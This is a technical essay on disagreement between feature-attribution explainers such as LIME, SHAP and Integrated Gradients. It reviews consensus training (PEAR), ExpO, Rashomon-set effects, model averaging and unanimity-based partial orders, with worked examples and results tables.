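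All these rules need enough voters to form a majority, but many practitioners have only LIME and SHAP. For example, the credit-scoring system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, published in August 2026, rescales LIME and SHAP scores to a common range, averages them and passes the top four features to a language model, which writes a short rationale for the loan decision. The order matters a great deal because a feature in fifth place is not among the main drivers that the language model receives.

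SHAP and LIME share only one feature in their top threes and eight in their top tens. Those eight features form 28 pairs. The Kendall correlation between the two orders is 0.43, so the methods agree on the order of 20 pairs and disagree on 8. A vote cannot settle those 8 pairs because each has one vote on either side. Under Kemeny–Young, SHAP's order, LIME's order and any other order that keeps the 20 agreed pairs tie with eight inversions each. Borda would usually pick one of these orders, but only by treating the size of a rank difference as evidence.

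The system's developers reject its averaging step on these grounds. They write that averaging two rankings that disagree on order produces a third that is "not the consensus of anything". They would instead take the intersection or the union of the sets of top features, with equal weight for each member. This keeps what the two methods agree on without inventing an order, but the developers did not test it.

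The agreement on the set is weaker than it looks. The model has 17 input columns, and two top tens chosen at random would share about six on average, and eight or more about 5 per cent of the time. The intersection also contains nearly half of all the columns, which is a long list for an applicant who wants to know the main reason for a refusal.

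## Training a model so that its explanations agree

When LIME and SHAP order two features differently, a vote between them ends in a tie. A developer who has not yet deployed the model can instead change it until the explainers agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, proposed the first method for this, called PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). It adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the loss penalizes differences between two explainers' scores as well as prediction errors. They aim to let developers control disagreement so that the choice of explainer matters less, but they don't claim that agreement in itself makes a model more interpretable.

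### The PEAR loss

For each training example, PEAR computes the ordinary task loss ℓ, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It then computes two attributions of the prediction and correlates them in two ways. The Pearson correlation p compares the scores themselves, and the Spearman correlation s compares the ranks of the features by absolute score. The whole loss is

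L = (1 − λ)ℓ − λ(μs + (1 − μ)p)

Both λ and μ lie between 0 and 1. A higher λ gives more weight to agreement and less to accuracy, and a higher μ gives more weight to ranks and less to raw scores.

The paper prints a plus sign where the formula above has a minus. Minimising the printed version would reward disagreement by pushing the correlations towards −1. The reported results show the opposite effect, so the plus is presumably a misprint. The printed correlation formulas also divide by the wrong lengths, so they would give two identical rankings of seven features a correlation of 0.2 instead of 1.

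Schwarzschild and colleagues use both Spearman and Pearson correlations because either can miss an agreement that people would recognise. In one example, two lists have scores of the same size but not always the same sign, and the Spearman correlation is 1 while the Pearson correlation is −0.83. In another, the scores are almost identical, so the Pearson correlation is 1, but tiny differences scramble the ranks.

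Training uses derivatives to adjust a model, and ranks don't have useful ones because a feature's rank stays constant until its score passes another feature's, then jumps. PEAR therefore uses soft ranks, which are decimals that change smoothly with the scores. Two features with nearly equal scores might have soft ranks of 1.4 and 1.6 instead of 1 and 2.

### The choice of explainers

The explainers must be differentiable too, and the team chose Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients must mean only the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input here. The full version, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the average gradient always equals the gradient, but the full version gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), as *Explainable Learning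 with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear model that predicts future capital from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Gradient ranks the second investment first because an extra dollar there brings in more. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the full version of Integrated Gradients ranks the first investment first, because it contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. The two rankings measure different things, so a loss that penalised disagreement between them would penalise this model even though it is easy to explain.

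On the three-feature function, Gradient gives (6, 1, 2.5) and the average gradient from the zero baseline is (2, 1/3, 2.5). Their Pearson correlation is 0.56 and their Spearman correlation is 0.5. With μ at 0.75, the value the team used in most experiments, the agreement term is 0.52 out of 1. Consensus training would change the function to raise that number.

### Agreement gained and accuracy lost

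The experiments used small networks, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, on three tabular datasets. Bank Marketing has six features, and California Housing and Electricity have seven each. The networks sorted examples into two classes of about equal size, and the team measured agreement on test data not used in training.

On California Housing, setting λ to 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients from 87 to 96 per cent. Seven features form 21 pairs, so the two explainers agreed on about 20 pairs instead of about 18. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose more, from 56 to 79 per cent, although the loss does not include that pair. Random orders would give 50 per cent. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also rose with λ on all three datasets.

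The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent, with μ at 0.75 for the networks that had consensus training.

| Model | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.4 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Network, λ = 0 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Network, λ = 0.25 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| Network, λ = 0.5 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 80.1 |
| Network, λ = 0.75 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 79.0 |

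Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats logistic regression, since a developer could otherwise use the simpler model and have little left to explain. Every network in the table meets this standard, but the loss looks larger when compared with the network's original advantage over logistic regression. On California Housing, the ordinary network beats logistic regression by 3.3 points, and consensus training at λ = 0.5 removes 1.7 of them, about half. On Electricity it removes 1.2 of 8.0 points, and on Bank Marketing almost nothing.

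The margin also depends on μ. With Pearson correlation alone and λ at 0.5, accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3 per cent, below logistic regression. The same setting did not lower accuracy on Electricity, but Spearman correlation alone lowered it to 79.6 per cent. The team found that the best μ varied from case to case, so a developer has to tune both λ and μ for each dataset.

### The random-feature test

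A network might satisfy the agreement term by making the explanations uninformative. To check, the team added as many random features as there were real ones, trained new networks, and counted how often an explainer's top five included at least one random feature. Random rankings would include one more than 98 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentages without consensus training and with it at λ = 0.5.

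| Explainer | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient×Input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

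(The Integrated Gradients figures stay close to Gradient's and far from Gradient×Input's, which is further evidence that the team used the average gradient.)

The paper's main example is LIME on Electricity, where the figure fell from 11.8 to 9.1 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that their loss function does not corrupt the explanations. This is fair for Bank Marketing and Electricity, where no figure rose. On California Housing, five of the six figures rose, and SHAP's more than doubled. Consensus training also removed the largest share of the network's advantage on this dataset.

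We can't tell from this test why the results changed. It assumes that a network ignores features with no predictive power, but a network can fit noise, and a faithful explainer should then identify the random features the network uses. If the team kept its usual schedule, the networks at λ = 0.5 trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 30, so longer training may explain some of the changes in either direction.

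Even a perfect result would leave most of the question unanswered, because the test doesn't check the order of the real features, which is what the explainers originally disagreed about. It only rules out explanations that fail to separate real features from noise. Seven real features can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and any of those orders would pass as long as no noise feature ranked in the top five.

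### Does consensus training make the model linear?

The simplest way to make the gradient at the input match the average gradient along a line is to make the model linear, so that its gradient is the same everywhere. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether their networks were becoming more linear. They fitted a linear model to the network's output score across a plane in input space through three random test points. Averaged over ten such planes for the Electricity data, the error of the fit fell as λ rose. The contour lines in plots of such planes also became straighter.

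They also tried to make networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights during training. Weight decay reduced the error of the linear fit by a similar amount, but agreement between explainers hardly improved. They conclude that linearity alone is not enough to produce consensus.

This can't hold without limit, because in an exactly linear model Gradient and the average gradient are always identical. The measure of linearity may be part of the problem. It is an absolute error, so halving the network's output score halves the error but changes no correlation between attributions. Weight decay tends to shrink scores, and may have lowered the error partly in this way. But it did more than rescale the scores, since the strongest weight decay also cut accuracy on Electricity from 81.3 to 76.9 per cent, and rescaling alone would leave every prediction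 the same. Dividing the error by the spread of the scores would have made the comparison cleaner.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, also report that standard penalties on the size of the weights did not make networks easier to explain. They argue that this is to be expected because a linear explanation can describe a linear model perfectly, however large its weights are. How easy a model is to explain depends on how much of its behaviour a linear explanation leaves out.

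### An easier model or better-matched explainers

Higher agreement after training has two possible readings. The model may have become easier to explain, so that each explainer now gives a more accurate account of it. Or training may have brought the explainers into line without making any of them more accurate. Both can happen with a perfect score on the agreement term, as two replacements for the three-feature function show:

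g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂/3 + 2.5x₃

h(x) = 3·min(x₁, x₂) + 2.5x₃

Like f, both give 5.5 at the input (1, 3, 1) and 0 at the baseline. The infidelity in the table is for the full version of Integrated Gradients and is measured by setting one feature at a time to zero.

| Function | Gradient | Average gradient | Integrated Gradients | True drops | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (6, 1, 2.5) | (2, 1/3, 2.5) | (2, 1, 2.5) | (3, 3, 2.5) | 1.67 |
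| g | (2, 1/3, 2.5) | (2, 1/3, 2.5) | (2, 1, 2.5) | (2, 1, 2.5) | 0 |
| h | (3, 0, 2.5) | (3, 0, 2.5) | (3, 0, 2.5) | (3, 3, 2.5) | 3 |

The function g fits the first reading because it is linear and Integrated Gradients now predicts every drop in output exactly. The function h fits the second reading because the gradient methods all agree that x₂ has no importance, even though setting it to zero lowers the output by 3, as much as any feature can. The methods now agree perfectly on h, but infidelity has risen from 1.67 to 3.

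The example h works at more than one input. Doubling all its inputs doubles its output, and any function with this property has the same gradient along a straight line from zero to the input. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, have this property if they lack bias terms (the constants that each neuron normally adds), even if they are far from linear. So a network could do very well on PEAR's agreement term while its explanations still left out the same things. These methods would also give a score of zero to a random fourth feature added to h, so h would pass the random-feature test.

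Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure infidelity before and after training, which would have been the most direct way to choose between the readings. The best evidence for the first reading is that agreement spread to LIME and SHAP. Neither needs the network's gradients, and on h the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 2.5), which do not match the gradient methods, so we would not expect a network that had only learned the trick in h to improve as much across so many pairs. The drift towards linearity also supports the first reading. I suspect that some of PEAR's gain is real simplification, but nobody has shown how much.

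There is reason for caution in results from a related kind of training, where the added loss rewards agreement between an explainer and human annotations instead of between two explainers. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews while also training its top-layer attention weights, used as an attribution, to match the words that people had marked as evidence. The attention weights' score for picking out those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score for DecompX, an explainer that traces contributions through every layer, rose only from 57.5 to 57.8, which shows that the training had changed little besides the top layer's attention.

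Forcing a match instead with an explainer that covers all the layers raised the DecompX score to 81.3. The network's use of words had evidently changed, but its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original task. PEAR's two explainers also depend on the entire network, so adjusting one layer can't make them agree. Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence makes PEAR harder to game, and perhaps also explains why PEAR reduces accuracy.

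Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran a similar test on images. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the correct answer. They then trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the clothing. The share of attribution falling on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy when the shortcut was scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. The gain in attribution carried over well to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and more weakly to LIME and SHAP.

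In one of their cases, the network did come to rely less on the shortcut and more on the clothing, yet the explanations became less faithful under every explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that training changed the explanations more than it changed the network's behaviour. That would be a partial version of the second reading, where the model improves but its explanations make the improvement look larger than it is.

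### Training for fidelity instead

Plumb and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by rewarding accurate explanations directly. Their method, ExpO, samples points around each training input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and adds the error of the fit to the loss. This raises the loss whenever a linear explanation would be inaccurate near the input, whether or not two explainers agree.

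On seven regression datasets, ExpO usually cut the error of LIME's explanations by more than half, with little change in accuracy and sometimes a gain. In a user study, participants used the explanations to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time. The team excluded six people who seemed to have clicked at random, leaving 54. Participants needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one. The ExpO network's explanations were more useful according to 28 participants, while 11 preferred the ordinary network's.

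ExpO's guarantee is limited because the method covers only a small neighbourhood around each input. The function h is exactly linear near (1, 3, 1), so ExpO would correct nothing there, even though a score of zero for x₂ is badly wrong about the effect of removing x₂. Still, Plumb and colleagues measured whether explanations predicted the model's behaviour and whether people could use them, and PEAR has had neither test.

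PEAR has had little testing. The team published its code as a Python package, *pear xai* (2023), but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment or tried it with another pair of explainers, with text or images, or with a larger network. The closest recent work is *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), which studies networks that process graphs and produce their own explanations. It compares a correction applied after training with an earlier method that trains the network to give self-consistent explanations. Training often worked better, but two of the networks needed an extra loss term to remain stable. That method makes one source of explanations consistent with itself, so its results don't show whether training for agreement between two explainers is a good idea.

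### A different model to explain

Consensus training produces a new model and explains that one, so it leaves the original conflict unresolved even when it works as intended. In the example above, when we set each input to zero, x₂ matters as much as x₁ in f but only half as much in g. The explanation of g, though exact, is therefore wrong about f. The two functions also make different predictions at other points, such as (2, 3, 1), where f gives 14.5 and g gives 7.5.

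In a real example from ExpO, LIME was used to explain two networks' valuations of one house in a Boston dataset. For the ordinary network, LIME gave the largest score to the distance from employment centres. For the ExpO network, it scored the share of lower-status residents in the neighbourhood highest. The two networks were about equally accurate across the dataset. An owner who asked what had most affected the valuation would get a different answer for each network, and each answer might be correct for its own network.

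A bank that has already refused an applicant can't use consensus training to explain the refusal, because the retrained network did not make that decision and might make a different one. On California Housing, average accuracy fell from 84.9 to 83.2 per cent, so typically at least 1.7 per cent of predictions must have changed, and probably more, since some changes would have corrected errors. Developers can use the method before deployment, when they are free to choose the model. They could also train several ordinary models and keep one whose explainers happen to agree.

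### Raising agreement without using explanations

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, raised agreement between explainers of text classifiers without putting an explanation in the loss. A network that reads text turns each word into an embedding eᵢ, a list of numbers representing it, and then into a hidden state hᵢ, which also reflects the words around it. Jukić and colleagues suspected that explainers disagree partly because the hidden states in a sentence become too similar, each representing the sentence more than its own word. They tested two existing loss terms that keep the states apart: conicity, designed by other researchers, and tying, which Tutek and Šnajder proposed in 2020.

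Conicity is the average cosine similarity between each of the T hidden states and their mean h̄, and training keeps it low:

conicity = (1/T) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Tying keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word:

tying = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

They applied both to an LSTM (a recurrent network) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). The tasks were to recognise subjective statements (SUBJ), positive film reviews (SST and IMDB), and questions about people rather than things (TREC). The table gives the average Pearson correlation between four explainers: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant of each.

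| Network and dataset | Neither term | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in all eight cases. Conicity raised it greatly in two, but lowered it on IMDB for the LSTM and made almost no difference in two of the DistilBERT cases. F1 fell by at most three points on the test data, largely because the team chose the strongest setting that kept the drop within three points on validation data. The LSTM agreement figures for ordinary training are somewhat inflated because DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant gave identical scores there, so one of the six pairs always had an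 agreement of 1.

Neither term contains an explanation, so training did not directly reward agreement between explainers. This makes the first reading more plausible here than it is for PEAR. Tying also limits how much the surrounding words can alter a word's representation, which should make the network treat words more independently. Ancona and colleagues found that their explainers all gave the same results on a very shallow network for film reviews, where each word contributed almost regardless of context. If tying has a similar effect, it increases agreement by producing a simpler model, and the explanations would again describe a different model from the one the developer started with.

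Jukić and colleagues note that earlier studies found these terms made attention weights more faithful, and suggest that low faithfulness and low agreement share a cause. They did not test whether the four explainers became more faithful. They also assume that a trained network can have only one correct ranking of its inputs, but the three-feature function is a counterexample.

### Pearson or Kendall

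The same paper argues for measuring agreement with Pearson's correlation rather than Kendall's, which counts the pairs of words that two lists put in the same order. In its example, two explainers score the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both give "great" by far the highest score (1.00 and 0.80). The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, and the explainers rank them in opposite orders. Most readers would say that the explainers agree, but Kendall's correlation is −0.43, because 15 of the 21 pairs conflict. Pearson's is 0.99.

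That is a good argument when a few words matter and the rest are noise. But one large score can dominate Pearson's correlation. Without "great", the correlation between the two lists is −1. A value of 0.99 would be misleading if the smaller scores mattered, as the second and third reasons for refusing a loan might.

Jukić and colleagues also note that Pearson correlations were consistently higher than Kendall correlations in their data, and take this as a sign that Pearson estimates agreement better. But the two measures are on different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of r corresponds to a Kendall correlation of (2/π)·arcsin(r), which is lower for any r between 0 and 1. On SUBJ, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 for the LSTM, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.44, and the actual Kendall value was 0.43. On IMDB,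 the Pearson correlation of 0.60 corresponds to 0.41, but the actual Kendall value was only 0.28. IMDB reviews are much longer, so the extra gap is consistent with the idea that many unimportant words lower Kendall's correlation. Attribution scores are seldom normally distributed, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

### Easy examples have disputed explanations

One might expect explainers to agree most on the examples that a network finds easy. Jukić and colleagues found the reverse. They recorded whether the network classified each example correctly after each of five passes through the training data. Easy examples were right all five times, ambiguous ones two or three times, and hard ones never. The average Pearson agreement with ordinary training was:

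| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

They suggest that easy examples contain more evidence than the network needs. Suppose a review calls a film superb, moving and a masterpiece, and any one of those words is enough for a positive rating. Deleting one changes nothing, so a method that deletes words one at a time gives all three a score near zero. A method that starts with no text and adds words has to divide the credit among them, and different methods will divide it differently. The gradients are also small, because small changes to the text barely affect such a confident prediction. Near the boundary between two classes, each word visibly affects the prediction, which gives the explainers more information.

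The team's measurements support part of this account. In the ordinary networks, small changes in the input altered the hidden representation less when the network was more confident, and tying removed most of that relationship. Tying also raised agreement in every group on every dataset, but agreement was still lower on the easy examples than on the ambiguous ones. If the pattern extends beyond text, a lender's explainers would disagree most about the applications that were easiest for its model to decide.

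## When equally accurate models are explained differently

Feature attributions can conflict when several explainers are applied to one model, and also when one explainer is applied to several equally accurate models. Consensus training can cause the second kind of conflict because it replaces one model with another that may predict about as well but need a different explanation.

Suppose two features always have equal values in the data, so that x₁ = x₂. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make the same prediction for every example. At the input (1, 1), using an all-zero baseline where the method needs one, Gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all return (2, 0) for the first function, (0, 2) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. The explainers agree about each function, and each score equals the drop in output when an analyst sets that feature to zero.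 The scores conflict only because the models differ, so a better explainer could not remove the conflict.

Whether this conflict matters depends on what question the explanation is meant to answer. If a bank used the model 2x₁ to refuse an applicant, the explanation of that model is the right one to give. Someone who wants to know which feature matters in the world learns little from any of the three lists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of good models, known as a Rashomon set.

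The two kinds of conflict also interact. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found that which pair of explainers disagrees most can change from one model to the next, so an analyst can't assume that a comparison of explainers will still hold after retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared the variation in SHAP scores from retraining the model with the variation from rerunning the explainer. Retraining generally caused more of the variation on small datasets such as German Credit, while rerunning the explainer caused more on two larger ones. Taking more samples should reduce the variation from rerunning the explainer, but it can't reduce the variation from retraining.

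### How often the explanations differ

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, published in March 2026, measures the second conflict on a large scale. The study trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It then compared their SHAP scores on the test examples, about 68 per cent of the total, that all five models put in the same class. On 20 of the datasets, 76.8 per cent of model pairs with the same prediction differed in at least one of their top three features. The figure was 87.6 per cent for pairs of a tree-based model and a logistic regression.

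A swap between third and fourth place is enough to make two top-three lists differ by one feature, and only 8.0 per cent of pairs had no top-three feature in common. But some of the differences would matter a great deal to the people concerned. For 200 people in American census data whose income the two models classified identically, XGBoost consistently gave most weight to marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression gave most weight to education, sex and age. A fairness auditor would question the role of sex in the logistic regression model but not in the XGBoost model.

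The phrase "same predictions" also overstates how similar the models are. They assigned the same class to each of these examples but may have given different probabilities, and they disagreed on nearly a third of the test data. Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2 per cent compared with 81.8 to 82.7 per cent for the others.

The study attributes the differences mainly to the type of model. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. Part of that gap may come from the explainers, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. When it used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study instead suggests that LIME hides differences between model types because it fits a linear model to every model it explains.

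A follow-up experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, against 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost draws no random samples at its default settings, which the main study used, so the two XGBoost models may have been identical. Random variation is harder to rule out for neural networks, which do vary with the seed. Two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly higher than the 0.53 for a linear model and a tree-based one in the same comparison.

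The study also includes a proof that the gap between trees and linear models persists however much data there is, provided the true relationship contains an interaction such as x₁²x₂. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, so it can't depend on the value of another feature, while the score from a tree can. *Can we Agree?* (2023), however, reports that the explanations of diverse good models converge as the sample grows. The two results may be compatible, because flexible models can all approach the same function, which a linear model can't represent. With enough data, though, a linear model that misses an important interaction will usually predict worse too, so it will no longer be one of the equally accurate models.

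Requiring models to be more accurate doesn't reliably make their attributions more similar. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared neural networks that predicted the same class for the same picture, and found that the similarity of their attributions hardly changed when the networks had to perform closer to the best model.

### Averaging the models

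One response is to average the models' outputs and explain the average model. This differs from averaging the lists from several explainers, although the arithmetic can be the same. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial Order in Chaos* that for explainers such as SHAP, the scores of an average model equal the average of the models' scores. For example, the average of the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ is x₁ + x₂, and their scores, (2, 0) and (0, 2), average to (1, 1). That result is the exact explanation of a model that someone could deploy, whereas a mixture of Gradient and Integrated Gradients need not be the exact explanation of anything. It is still wrong about 2x₁ and 2x₂, so a bank that reports it must also use the average model to make its decisions.

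In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how many models must be averaged to get consistent explanations. They trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then drew separate groups of networks, averaged each group, and checked whether two averages gave the same applicant the same top five features, in any order, with the same signs.

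The median chance of a match on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about loan defaults, rose from 50 per cent for single networks to 95 per cent for averages of 20. A gain like this is expected statistically, because the networks are all trained in the same way and averages of larger groups therefore approach the same limit. For averages of 20, the typical gap between two sets of scores is √20, or about 4.5, times smaller than for single networks.

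Training 20 networks is expensive, so the team tried two ways of getting more variety from fewer. Weight perturbation makes many copies of a trained network, adds random noise to the weights or biases of one layer (the first worked best), and averages the copies. Mode connectivity trains a curved path between the weights of two networks, ω₁ and ω₂, along which the loss stays nearly constant:

ω(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂, for t from 0 to 1

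Training bends the path by adjusting θ, after which every point on the path is another usable network. The combined method samples networks along these paths and perturbs each one. The table gives the mean chance of a match, in per cent, for SmoothGrad when each average starts from four trained networks.

| Dataset (input columns) | Single network | Plain average | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
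| HELOC (23) | 6 | 25 | 55 |
| German Credit (70) | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| Adult Income (6) | 29 | 48 | 61 |
| Default Credit (90) | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 57 | 75 | 83 |

The combined method always helps, but on the two datasets with the most columns, more than four fifths of matches still fail. The ensembles also agree only with others built the same way. Ley and colleagues used one set of training options per dataset, and an average of tree-based models might well produce a different list.

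They measured how similar the explanations were, but not whether the explanations were faithful. This matters because, in their tests, adding more noise to the weights could keep making the explanations more alike even as accuracy fell. They therefore capped the noise at a level that reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point. Within that limit, averaging has an advantage over consensus training because it usually improves predictions a little.

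### Choosing a model with the expected ranking

A second response uses the variety among models instead of averaging it away. If many models predict equally well, a developer can look for one whose explanation suits the people who will read it. Li, Deng and Barnard (2024), in *EXAGREE*, automate that search. A stakeholder, such as a doctor or a loan officer, supplies a ranking of the features, and the method looks for a good model that matches it:

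1. Start from a trained model and generate variants of it. Each variant is the original model combined with a mask, which has one number per feature. Keep the variants whose loss is at most 5 per cent above the original's.
2. Train a small neural network to predict a variant's feature scores from its mask. This gives the search derivatives to follow.
3. Adjust 50 masks at once to minimise the objective below.
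4. Calculate the actual feature scores of the resulting models and keep the best match.

The objective is

L = −ρ + L_sign + λ₁L_sparsity + λ₂L_diversity

where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the stakeholder's, averaged over the masks. As in PEAR, soft ranks make it differentiable. L_sign penalises scores with an unexpected sign, and the last two terms encourage variety within and between the masks. The search uses several masks because different rankings can match the target equally well. For the target order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, both 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 have a correlation of 0.8.

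No stakeholders took part in the main experiments, so Li and colleagues used logistic regression coefficients as the expected ranking throughout. The table shows how the search changed neural networks on three of the six datasets. Each prediction gap is the average change in output after perturbing either the features that the explanation ranks as important or those it ranks as unimportant. A larger gap is better for important features, and a smaller gap is better for unimportant ones.

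| Dataset | Correlation with expected ranking | Gap, important features | Gap, unimportant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Synthetic | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| COMPAS | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

The models moved towards the expected ranking, sometimes only slightly, while the scores in the two columns that measure how well the explanation matches the model hardly changed. Li and colleagues still describe the result as greater faithfulness because they assume that higher agreement with the target ranking implies it. That assumption fails for a neural network, which need not work like a logistic regression.

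It fails even when the starting model is the logistic regression. On Adult Income, the chosen explainer's feature ranking for that model had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's coefficients. The search raised the correlation to 0.93 by switching to a different model, so the new explanation better matches the coefficients of a model that is no longer in use.

When a search finds a model that matches an expected ranking, the match therefore reflects a preference imposed on the choice of model and provides no evidence about the model the search started from. It does show that the data permit a good model with roughly that ranking, but they may also permit one with the opposite ranking. A failed search could reveal more. Li and colleagues prove that no good model ranks feature A first if the highest score A gets in any good model is below the lowest score feature B gets in any. An expert who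 expected A to come first would then have to give up either that expectation or some accuracy. However, establishing this requires bounds on the whole set of good models, and Li and colleagues' method only samples it.

A hospital might reasonably choose, among equally accurate models, one that relies on measurements its staff trust. But people should know when someone chose a model for its explanation. A bank could run the same search to find a model whose explanation ranks race low. Whether this made its decisions fairer would depend on whether the new model relied less on race and on features that stand in for it. When there are several stakeholders, the method finds a model for each, but the bank can use only one model for each decision.

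### Keeping only what every good model supports

Laberge and colleagues take a more cautious approach. They report a statement about the features only if every model in the set of good models supports it. The set contains all models of a given type whose average loss on the data is at most ε. For each prediction, they apply three tests in order:

1. All the models must agree on whether the prediction is above or below the average prediction. Otherwise there is no common fact to explain.
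2. A feature stays in the explanation only if its score has the same sign in every model.
3. Feature A ranks above feature B only if A's score is at least as large as B's, ignoring sign, in every model. If two models conflict, the pair is incomparable.

The result is a partial order, which users see as a diagram with arrows between some pairs of features and none between others.

One example of the approach uses five small neural networks trained on 1,000 points from the function −8cos(x₁ − x₂)cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃ plus a little noise. A fourth feature has no effect. The function treats x₁ and x₂ identically, so at an input where the two are equal, neither should rank above the other. But four of the networks rank x₂ above x₁, and the fifth, which has the second-lowest test error, ranks x₁ first.

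Averaging the SHAP scores gives 3.90 for x₁, 4.65 for x₂, 2.23 for x₃ and −0.15 for x₄. This hides the dissenting network and makes x₂ appear more important than x₁. Averaging the ranks gives the same order. The unanimity rule does not rank x₁ and x₂ against each other, but it puts both above x₃ and drops x₄ because the networks disagree about its sign. This describes the function better than the averages do. However, the average of the five networks is itself a model, with a lower test error than any of them, and it does give x₂ more weight at that input. Averaging the scores therefore misleads someone who wants to learn about the function, but not someone who wants to explain the average network.

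Checking every good model sounds impossible, since there are usually infinitely many. For some types of model it reduces to a short calculation. In an additive model, the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. Let ŵ be the weights with the lowest squared error and L̂ that error. The good models are then all those with weights w that satisfy

(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ) ≤ ε − L̂

where A is the matrix of average products of the model's inputs. This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the best model. Each feature's score is a linear function of the weights, and so is the difference between two scores. Any such function aᵀw has a range over the ellipsoid of

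aᵀŵ ± √(ε − L̂) · ‖A^(−1/2)a‖

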